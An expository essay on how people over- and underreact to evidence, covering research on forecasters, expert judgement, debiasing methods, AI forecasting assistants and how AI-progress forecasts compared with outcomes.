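
Augenblick and colleagues next asked 500 basketball fans how a scored or missed shot changed a team's chance of winning. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about who will win than one in the first few minutes. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times as much weight as a calculator based on past games did, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds as much.

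The estimates here were k = 0.40 and β = 0.41, which put the crossover at a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The crossover depends on what people regard as typical news in a given setting, so it won't always be 1.8. The theory doesn't explain how people decide what is typical. Without knowing that, we can't use the formula to predict whether a geneticist will overreact to a study with a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

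The team also studied people with more at stake, using data from about 260,000 sporting events on Betfair and from options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Nobody knows how strong each piece of news was in these markets, so the team used Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement with uncertainty reduction. They assumed that news is weak long before the outcome and strong just before it.

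In all five sports studied, betting prices moved too much early on and too little near the end. Even when play gave bettors no new information, the implied probability typically moved about as much as it would in a rise of three percentage points followed by an equal fall. In basketball, the switch from too much movement to too little came around the end of the third quarter, roughly when it had for the fans. Option prices also moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry.

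The market results are less direct evidence than the experiments because prices don't measure any one person's beliefs. Base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement, but it alone would not easily explain why markets moved too little near the end.

Scientists' reactions to strong evidence fit the formula only in part. McDiarmid's psychologists saw disappointing replications with an average likelihood ratio of about 31. Using the card-deck estimates, the formula predicts that they would treat this as a ratio of about 9. They treated it as 4, so they underreacted even more than predicted. Part of the difference may be that the psychologists had doubts about the replications, while the people looking at cards had no reason to doubt what they saw.

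### When people overlook several features

People who misjudge only one feature of the evidence see strong signals as weaker than they are and weak signals as stronger. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, showed that people who misjudge several features can instead overreact to both weak and strong signals.

Suppose an analyst is forecasting next month's profits for a firm whose profits have just jumped above their usual level. If we ignore what the jump implies about the firm's long-run average, her forecast should rise by the size of the jump times its persistence, meaning the share of the jump that will remain next month.

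Bastianello and Imas assume that people only partly notice each feature and fill in the rest from experience:

perceived value = attention × true value + (1 − attention) × default value

In the experiment that Bastianello and Imas (2025) presented in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, people making forecasts gave persistence an attention of 0.4 and the size of the jump 0.8. Their default persistence was 0.9, and their default jump was a medium-sized one. If a medium jump is 100, an analyst with these habits would respond as follows:

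| | Small jump (50) | Large jump (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence 0.9: correct rise | 45 | 180 |
| Persistence 0.9: her rise | 54 | 162 |
| Persistence 0.1: correct rise | 5 | 20 |
| Persistence 0.1: her rise | 35 | 104 |

When jumps last, she overreacts to the small one and underreacts to the large one, as Augenblick's team would predict. When they fade quickly, she overreacts to both, and her error is larger for the large jump because she has noticed its size but not that it will soon disappear.

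This account also explains why experiments with urns and surveys of forecasters tend to give opposite results. Bastianello and Imas had some participants judge whether a firm was good or bad and others forecast its profits. When asked what kind of process came to mind, those judging the firm tended to think of coin flips, while those forecasting profits thought of companies. So the two groups drew on different experiences to fill in what they had overlooked.

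When extra questions drew their attention to persistence, people took more account of it afterwards but less account of the size of the jump. An expert who learns to watch for one neglected feature may therefore start to neglect another.

### Two signs of a rare event

These accounts all concern how people judge a signal's strength, but people can also go wrong when they combine two signals. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two independent tests for it. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. What is the chance that a baby who tests positive on both has it?

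The right answer is 98.3%, although most people expect a moderate one. A positive result on test B raises the odds that the baby has the trait from 1:99 to 1:4, so its likelihood ratio is about 25. The test looks unimpressive because a positive result still leaves an 80% chance that the baby doesn't have the trait. A positive result on test A takes the odds to 7:3, and multiplying these by 25 gives about 58:1.

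Piccione and Rubinstein gave a version of this problem to 93 students, telling them that "a very small proportion" of babies had the trait. Only 3% of the students gave an answer high enough to be correct. Twenty per cent averaged the two figures and answered 45%, 14% gave the higher figure of 70%, and another 14% multiplied the figures and answered 14%. Only about a fifth gave an answer above 70%, so most did not see that positive results on both tests should make the trait more likely than a positive result on the better test alone.

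The students weren't paid for accuracy and spent a median of only two minutes on the problem. But Piccione and Rubinstein report that the answer also surprised many of their colleagues, including some who work with probabilities.

The same mistake could delay the discovery of an outbreak. Suppose a dangerous virus has a 1% chance of being present in a city. Hospital records alone would raise this to 20%, and so would sewage tests alone. If the two sources are independent, together they should raise it to 86%. A committee that averages the two estimates will stay at 20%.

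Averaging is sometimes right, however. If both reports rely on the same blood samples, the second adds little, and 20% may be a good answer. People often hear opinions based on the same evidence, which could be one reason averaging comes naturally.

Piccione and Rubinstein also model a society in which everyone averages. Each newcomer gets one private clue about a yes-or-no question and hears the opinion of one randomly chosen member. If clues are right two-thirds of the time and newcomers average the two, nobody's confidence ever rises above 67%, however many people have joined. A society of Bayesians could settle on the truth. No real scientific field works like this, but the model shows how evidence can accumulate without anyone becoming more certain.

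### Why the average forecaster looks slower than each forecaster

Economists write their test for overreaction, which checks whether revisions predict errors, as an equation:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

If b is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision than the revised forecast, so the revisions were too small. If b is negative, the revisions were too large. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) applied this test to the average forecast of professional economic forecasters and found underreaction, while Bordalo and colleagues (2020) found mostly overreaction in individual forecasts.

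Both findings can be true of the same people. Suppose inflation will be either 2% or 4% with equal probability, so everyone starts by expecting 3%. Each forecaster then gets a private clue that is right three times out of four. After a clue that points up, the correct forecast is 3.5%, but they overreact and say 3.8%. After a clue that points down, they say 2.2%.

When a forecaster raises her forecast by 0.8 points, it is on average 0.3 points too high, so b is −0.375. Suppose inflation will be 4%. Three-quarters of the forecasters predict 3.8% and a quarter predict 2.2%, so the average forecast is 3.4%. It has risen by 0.4 points and is still 0.6 points too low, so b is 1.5. The average forecast has therefore underreacted even though every forecaster has overreacted.

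This happens because the forecasters know more as a group than any one of them does. If they pooled their thousands of independent clues, they could be almost certain that inflation will be 4%, but each has seen only one clue. Even if they were all perfect Bayesians, the average forecast would rise only to 3.25%, and b would be 3. A positive b for the average forecast therefore does not prove that anyone is biased.

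Similarly, if each laboratory in a scientific field has seen only its own results, the field's average opinion may change slowly even though no scientist is stubborn. This can't explain why the psychologists in McDiarmid's study underreacted, because they all received the pooled results of the replications they were judging.

*Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) estimated several biases for each participant in a laboratory experiment. Participants differed widely, but most of the biases cancelled out across the group. So a group whose average belief revision looks about right may contain many people who overreact and many who underreact.

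### Where the explanations disagree

Griffin and Tversky, Massey and Wu, and Augenblick's team all expect people to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, and their explanations can apply at the same time. Augenblick and colleagues showed some participants several cards and found that they reacted less to these than to one card of the same total strength. The reduction was about the same at every strength, so neglect of sample size seems to add to the tendency to treat evidence as if it were of middling strength.

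But the pull towards middling strength can't explain most of the answers about the newborns. People affected only by this pull would still know that a second positive test is bad news. If they underestimated test B by as much as the card-deck formula predicts, they would answer about 95%. Most of the students said 70% or less, which suggests that they did not know whether the second test should raise or lower their estimate.

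Diagnostic expectations, the economists' formula for how people exaggerate news, also conflict with some of the data. With a fixed positive θ, the formula predicts that forecasters overreact to every kind of news. Yet in surveys, forecasters overreact less to news about persistent quantities, which change slowly, and they underreact to news about some of them, such as short-term interest rates. News about a persistent quantity is strong evidence about its future, so the pattern fits both Augenblick's explanation and Bastianello and Imas's.

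The theories differ most clearly over evidence that is both strong and surprising, such as a careful experiment that contradicts a trusted theory. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas) predicts that people overreact to surprising information and underreact to expected information. Augenblick's model predicts underreaction because the evidence is strong.

McDiarmid's results offer some support for both. The psychologists underreacted to strong evidence, whether it was for or against an effect. But they had expected most of the effects to be real, so the disappointing replications surprised them more. They changed their beliefs by about 40% as much as that evidence warranted (measured in log odds), compared with 24% for the encouraging replications. Surprise may have partly offset their tendency to underrate strong evidence, bringing them closer to the right answer.

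## When expertise protects against these biases, and what else helps

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein agreed on most points, including when to trust an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree about experts when they began working together. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose quick judgements were usually right, while Kahneman had studied quick judgements that were wrong.

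### Regular surroundings and clear feedback

Klein had studied fire crew commanders, who rarely compared options. They thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Other researchers in his field studied nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but careful interviews uncovered the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

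As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough to provide cues to what will happen, and the expert must have long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". A burning building usually shows signs that it is about to collapse, and the fire commander soon finds out whether it did. Share prices do not meet the first condition, because if public information could predict a price, buyers would already have acted on it.

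People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions usually came true. A milder version of this problem could explain why Morgan's practitioners overestimated pneumonia. If a doctor gives antibiotics to a patient who only has a virus, the patient will probably recover anyway, and the doctor will think the diagnosis was correct.

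The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed which professions develop real expertise. Physicists, astronomers, livestock judges and test pilots did well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some parts of their work and poor at others, so they appeared in both groups. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm.

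A physicist who suspects that a detector is faulty can often find out the same afternoon, but if she thinks a new result should barely change her confidence in a theory, she may wait twenty years to learn whether she was right. So physicists can be excellent at running experiments and still state the overly narrow error margins that Henrion and Fischhoff found.

Experts can't tell from their own confidence which kind of judgement they are making, because a coherent story feels convincing even when little evidence supports it. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring how sure an expert feels and asking instead whether the task is predictable and how the expert learned it.

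### Weather forecasters

Few professionals meet both conditions as well as weather forecasters, who answer the same questions every day and see the results the next day. Revealing serious overconfidence might take twenty forecasts of 90%, which a weather forecaster could make in a few months, while a political analyst who makes five-year forecasts might need most of a career.

Forecasters weren't always good at this, as Brier's sample from around 1950 showed. Public forecasts across the United States began to include probabilities of rain in 1965, and Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), included two experiments in which forecasters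 gave ranges for the day's highest or lowest temperature. Ranges that should have contained the true figure 50% of the time did so 45% of the time in one experiment and 54% in the other. Ranges that should have contained it 75% of the time did so 73% and 79% of the time.

Feedback is probably only part of the reason, because forecasters also had increasingly good computer models to start from. But Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are worse at predicting hail, which is rarer than rain and gives them less practice.

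### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts who lack such feedback. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected more than 80,000 probabilities from them over almost two decades. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's military spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

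About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain or nearly certain did not happen. Overall, the experts would have scored better by giving all three outcomes the same probability, and simple rules that extended recent trends also beat them.

Kahneman and Klein are a little harsh in saying that these experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. The people who matched the specialists were mainly experts from other fields, and undergraduates who had read a short briefing did clearly worse than both groups. General knowledge of politics seems to have helped, but specialising in a country or topic added almost nothing.

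Tetlock also tested how the experts responded to being wrong. He asked some of them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of a country was correct, and how likely if a rival view was. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view, which gives an outcome a 5% chance, while the rival view gives it 50%. If it happens, her own figures imply a likelihood ratio of 10 against her, and her confidence should fall to 29%. Experts who lost such bets typically moved much less than this, and they explained why in several ways:

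- **Something unforeseeable interfered.** The theory was sound, but a shock from outside upset the forecast.
- **It almost happened.** Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point to the 1991 coup, which they thought had nearly succeeded.
- **It will happen later.** Only the timing was wrong.
- **It was the right mistake.** Overestimating an enemy, for example, was safer than underestimating one.

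Any of these excuses can be true, and some failures are bad luck. But the experts used the excuses selectively, since those whose forecasts came true seldom said they had almost been wrong.

Kahneman and Klein attribute the specialists' poor forecasts to the task, because they think long-term political forecasting is impossible. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each had about an even chance of being born a girl, and nobody can say how the twentieth century would have gone if one of them had been. This is a good explanation of why specialists couldn't tell likely events from unlikely ones. It doesn't explain their overconfidence, because an expert who knows the task is impossible can give each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance and be perfectly calibrated.

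### Do forecasting questions test what experts know?

A specialist on Syria could object that Tetlock's kind of test misses most of her knowledge. She may know how the army chooses its officers and which families the government depends on, but if she is asked whether the president will leave office by the first of May, the answer may depend on an illness or a stray shell. Much of her work is explaining what has happened, or advising on what would happen if a government imposed sanctions. That advice is hard to score, because we only see what follows from the choice the government makes.

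The objection is partly right. An expert who forecasts poorly may still give useful explanations, just as a seismologist can understand faults without being able to predict the date of an earthquake. The evidence also covers a narrow range of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that the best forecasters have proved themselves on questions like who will win the next election, but that there is much less evidence about how they handle long-term or very strange events.

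But Tetlock's experts could have said that they didn't know, and they often said "certain" instead. If their detailed knowledge had been useful for forecasting, it should have given them an advantage over experts from other fields. Knowledge can help with shorter-range forecasts, however. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) examined 743 people's forecasts of 199 events over two years and found that political knowledge predicted accuracy, as did intelligence and open-mindedness.

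### A 45-minute course and a team

Those forecasts came from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. During the tournament's first two years, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues ran randomised trials of ways to improve forecasts, which they reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014).

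Some volunteers took a probability course of about 45 minutes, where they learned to start from how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Volunteers worked either alone or in online teams of up to 25, where they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning. These are the first-year Brier scores (lower is better) for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project used Brier's original scale, which gives scores twice as large as the scale used here, so these figures are half the published ones.

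| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no course | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Alone, with course | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
| Team, no course | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| Team, with course | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.095 |

For people working alone, the course reduced the score by 6% to 10%. Working in teams made little difference in the first week but reduced the score by 29% in the last, presumably because members had found more information to share by then. Team members also received advice on working together, so discussion may not explain the whole reduction. In the second year, the course still helped people who worked alone, but trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week and had the same score in the last.

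After the first year, the project put its 60 best performers into elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the middle two weeks of the second year's questions, they scored 0.095, against 0.140 for ordinary trained teams. The comparison was not randomised, because the project chose these people for their accuracy. But their success shows that the first-year results were not mainly luck, and that political events a few months away are more predictable than Kahneman and Klein's verdict on long-term forecasts might suggest.

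Training didn't eliminate overconfidence. Across the project, when people said 100% soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70% of the time, no better than Tetlock's experts when they were nearly certain. The advice to start from base rates can also fail in individual cases. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at the base rate of about 20% and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

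Removing biases was one of the course's aims, but it also improved accuracy by reducing noise. Satopää and colleagues later reanalysed the project's data and found that training, teams and the selection of top performers had all helped partly in this way. Someone who has learned a routine for making estimates will give steadier answers, even if she is as biased as before.

### Do small revisions make forecasts better?

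The project's best forecasters also revised their forecasts often and by small amounts. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who answered questions on their own over the four years. The average person made one forecast and one revision per question, and the average revision was 20 percentage points. On a separate set of questions, people who revised more often than the median, and by less, scored 0.146, compared with 0.216 for those who made rare, large revisions.

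Atanasov and colleagues tested whether smaller revisions would have helped everyone by recalculating each person's final forecasts as if all their revisions had been smaller or larger. Making the revisions 30% smaller worsened the average score by up to 4%, while making them 20% to 30% larger improved it by only 0.3%. Even people who already made small revisions would have gained slightly from making larger ones.

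So small revisions appear to be mainly a sign of a good forecaster. People who took small steps made better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. If the right answer is 20%, someone who starts at 25% needs a small revision, and someone who starts at 70% needs a large one. Telling the second person to take small steps would leave her close to 70%.

There is stronger evidence that frequent revision itself helps. People who often revised their forecasts were no more accurate than others at first, but their final forecasts were better. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics, so the benefit may come from following events closely. People who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse, so returning to a question isn't enough.

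The training trial doesn't establish that smaller revisions make forecasts more accurate. Trained people's revisions were 12% smaller, and Atanasov and colleagues calculated that this accounted for 29% of the benefit of training. But nobody assigned people at random to make small or large revisions. If training improved their first forecasts, their later revisions would have been smaller even if the size of revisions had no effect on accuracy.

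The recalculation suggests that people revised slightly too little, yet their forecasts moved too much by Augenblick and Rabin's test. Overconfident first forecasts could explain both results. Suppose someone says 90% when the evidence supports 60%, then lowers her forecast to 75%. Her movement is 0.02 and her uncertainty has risen by 0.10, so her excess movement on the test is 0.12, even though she should have lowered her forecast further.

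Small revisions aren't a sign of skill in every field. Atanasov and colleagues cite a study of experts who adjusted the predictions of statistical models. The experts' large adjustments improved the predictions but their small ones made them worse, perhaps because some experts made small changes just to show they were paying attention. In fields where a few major results provide most of the news, such as clinical trials, a good forecaster should sometimes make a very large revision.

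### Considering the opposite

In Lord and colleagues' experiment on the death penalty, people found fault with whichever study they disliked. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the experiment with two sets of instructions. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which had no effect. They told others to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. These participants' views did not become more extreme.

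The method also reduces anchoring, including among experts. For *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer showed an old car to 60 German mechanics and dealers and suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Those given the higher figure valued the car at about 1,000 marks more, on average, than those given the lower one. When the experimenter added that a friend thought the suggested price was wrong, and asked what might count against it, the difference fell to about 350 marks.

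Klein's version for groups is the premortem. Team members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, take two minutes to write down why, and read out their reasons one by one, starting with the leader. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts they tend to keep to themselves once a group has committed to a plan. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain, but more criticisms don't necessarily make forecasts more accurate.

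Asking people for too many alternatives can be counterproductive. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently. People found this hard, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable. A doctor who wants to avoid premature closure may do better to ask for two other diagnoses than ten.

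### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

In an ordinary meeting, whoever speaks first can anchor everyone else. Structured elicitation avoids this by having experts write down their estimates privately before they see anyone else's. They then see the whole group's answers, usually without names, and exchange reasons. They make new private estimates, and the organiser averages them. In the oldest version, the Delphi method, the experts stay apart throughout and the organiser passes comments between them, but newer versions let them talk to each other.

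In the earlier trials reviewed by Rowe and Wright (1999) in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. These counts don't show how large the improvements were, and many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions.

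Fraser and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing scientific judgement in *Predicting Reliability Through Structured Expert Elicitation with the repliCATS Process*, where groups discussed and assessed claims from the social and behavioural sciences. In a validation study of 25 claims, the groups' final estimates correctly classified 84% as replicable or not. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%, and the result doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the discussion.

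Discussion is most useful when the experts know different things, like the inflation forecasters who had each seen only one clue. If experts all rely on the same newspaper article, discussing it can just make them overconfident. So it helps to ask people where their evidence came from as well as what they think.

### Weighting experts by test questions

The usual average weights every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field, to which only the organiser knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

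Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value below her low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above. Suppose Anna's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, while Ben's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Anna scores 0.62 and Ben about 0.0001. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, which discourages people from giving enormous ranges to be safe. If Anna's and Ben's ranges are equally narrow, she gets more than 4,000 times his weight. In practice, the method often gives someone like Ben no weight.

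Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 professional studies. They set the performance weights using 80% of the test questions and checked the results on the rest. Performance weighting scored better overall in 26 of the 33 studies. Its combined forecasts were about twice as informative, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high as under equal weighting. An organisation mainly worried about overconfidence might prefer equal weights.

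The method also assumes that skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. Fractionated expertise is a reason to doubt this when the two sets of questions are very different. An engineer who knows how often valves fail may still be a poor judge of how often three safety systems will fail together.

### Formulas and AI assistants

Sometimes a formula can replace the expert's judgement entirely. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate than clinicians in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician. Almost every formula was more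 accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

AI assistants can help with questions that nobody has a formula for. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an assistant to consult. One assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. Another was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both newer assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group.

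Oddly, the assistant with bad habits helped almost as much as the good one. When the team left out one unusual question, the good assistant was ahead, with an improvement of 41% against 29%, but the team had not planned this analysis in advance. People may have benefited mostly from the facts the assistants supplied, and much less from any correction of their biases.

People don't always make good use of an AI system's answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. One possible reason access helped so little is that doctors gave GPT-4's suggestions too little weight once they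 had formed their own opinion.

Both trials used models much weaker than those of 2026, when AI systems forecast about as well as professionals. In Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots, but the margin could easily be chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters, though the institute had last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024.

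An accurate AI assistant could still pass on other people's overreactions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the betting prices it had received. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the American central bank would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, which proved right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose this example, but the risk is real for anyone who consults an AI system that relies heavily on market prices.

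### When a remedy for one error worsens another

Atanasov and colleagues note that American intelligence training stresses the danger of reacting too little to new evidence, and that this could make analysts overreact. The card-deck experiment from the previous section shows how. Suppose people with its typical errors follow the advice and treat every piece of evidence as half as strong again as it seems:

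| Diamonds in the two decks | Correct answer | Typical answer | After the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| 64% and 36% | 64% | 64% | 70% |
| 95% and 5% | 95% | 88% | 95% |

The advice corrects the underreaction to strong evidence, but it introduces an error where the response to moderate evidence was already right, and it worsens the overreaction to weak evidence. An epidemiologist who reads the news every day sees far more weak evidence than strong, so following the advice could easily make her less accurate. Better advice would depend on the strength of the evidence. She should revise her beliefs more than feels natural after a large, careful study, and less than feels natural after a headline.

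Starting from base rates directly addresses the biologist's error with her three mice, and natural frequencies can help her use the base rate once she has it. This approach should also help someone who overreacts to the latest case. But it has the opposite risk, because it can make people slow to revise their beliefs when the world has changed. This could happen to an epidemiologist who judges the first weeks of a pandemic by the last thirty winters.

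Considering the opposite suits overconfident people, whether they have just jumped to a conclusion or have defended one for years. It could harm people who are already too cautious. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study gained too little confidence from successful replications, and listing reasons for doubt might have led them to gain even less.

Averaging several experts' estimates reduces noise and softens overreactions. But if the experts have independent evidence, the average can be too cautious, as it was for the committee that averaged two estimates of the risk from a virus. For this reason, the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts pushed the average towards 0% or 100%. If the experts have all relied on the same study, pushing the average this way leads the whole group to make the biologist's mistake.

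## AI researchers' forecasts of progress and what happened

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

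AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, 28 years before the researchers' median forecast date. OpenAI's system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down even when the flow starts out smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof, which also passed a check in the programming language Lean. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It was widely seen as the biggest open question in pure mathematics, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026).

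A median date doesn't show how likely the researchers thought an early solution was. In 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues asked experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* for the probability that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve it. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd, a panel member, said 7% by the end of 2027. This miss alone is only weak evidence that the experts were biased.

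People with access to the unreleased model were surprised too. OpenAI set it to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, a week before announcing the proof. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). So outsiders' ignorance of what the companies had built can't fully explain the surprise.

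### The expert panel's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

Three of the questions concern standard measures of AI ability. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems, and the panel forecast scores on its hardest category. The evaluation organisation METR devised the third measure, the time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes at a given success rate. Length is the time a human expert needs, so an 80% time horizon of three hours means that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert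 three hours.

| | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (panel experts, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hardest problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (panel experts, late 2025) | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
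| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (panel experts, April–May 2026) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath and revenue outcomes are Todd's figures. The public had expected a FrontierMath score of only 50% by 2030, so the experts were closer, though their forecasts were still years too slow. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

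The time-horizon forecast may be the most informative, because AI had nearly reached it before the survey ended. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Eighteen days later, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected 3.4 hours by December, and the superforecasters 3.5. Todd had predicted six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

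The programming result is less reliable than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the panel had expected in 2030. But a reader pointed out beneath the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems.

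A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time. If ten such models took the test, the chance that at least one would do so is about 39%, and the record counts only the best score. Luck could therefore explain a score of 33%, but hardly the 53% that Todd reports for the end of 2025. If that score also came from 15 problems, the model solved eight, and a model with a true rate of 14% would solve eight or more less than once in 2,000 attempts.

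### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters had made the same kind of mistake three years earlier. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential* risk tournament compares their answers with the first 38 outcomes. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

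| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. This is an exception to the usual finding that knowing a field adds little to forecasting skill. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

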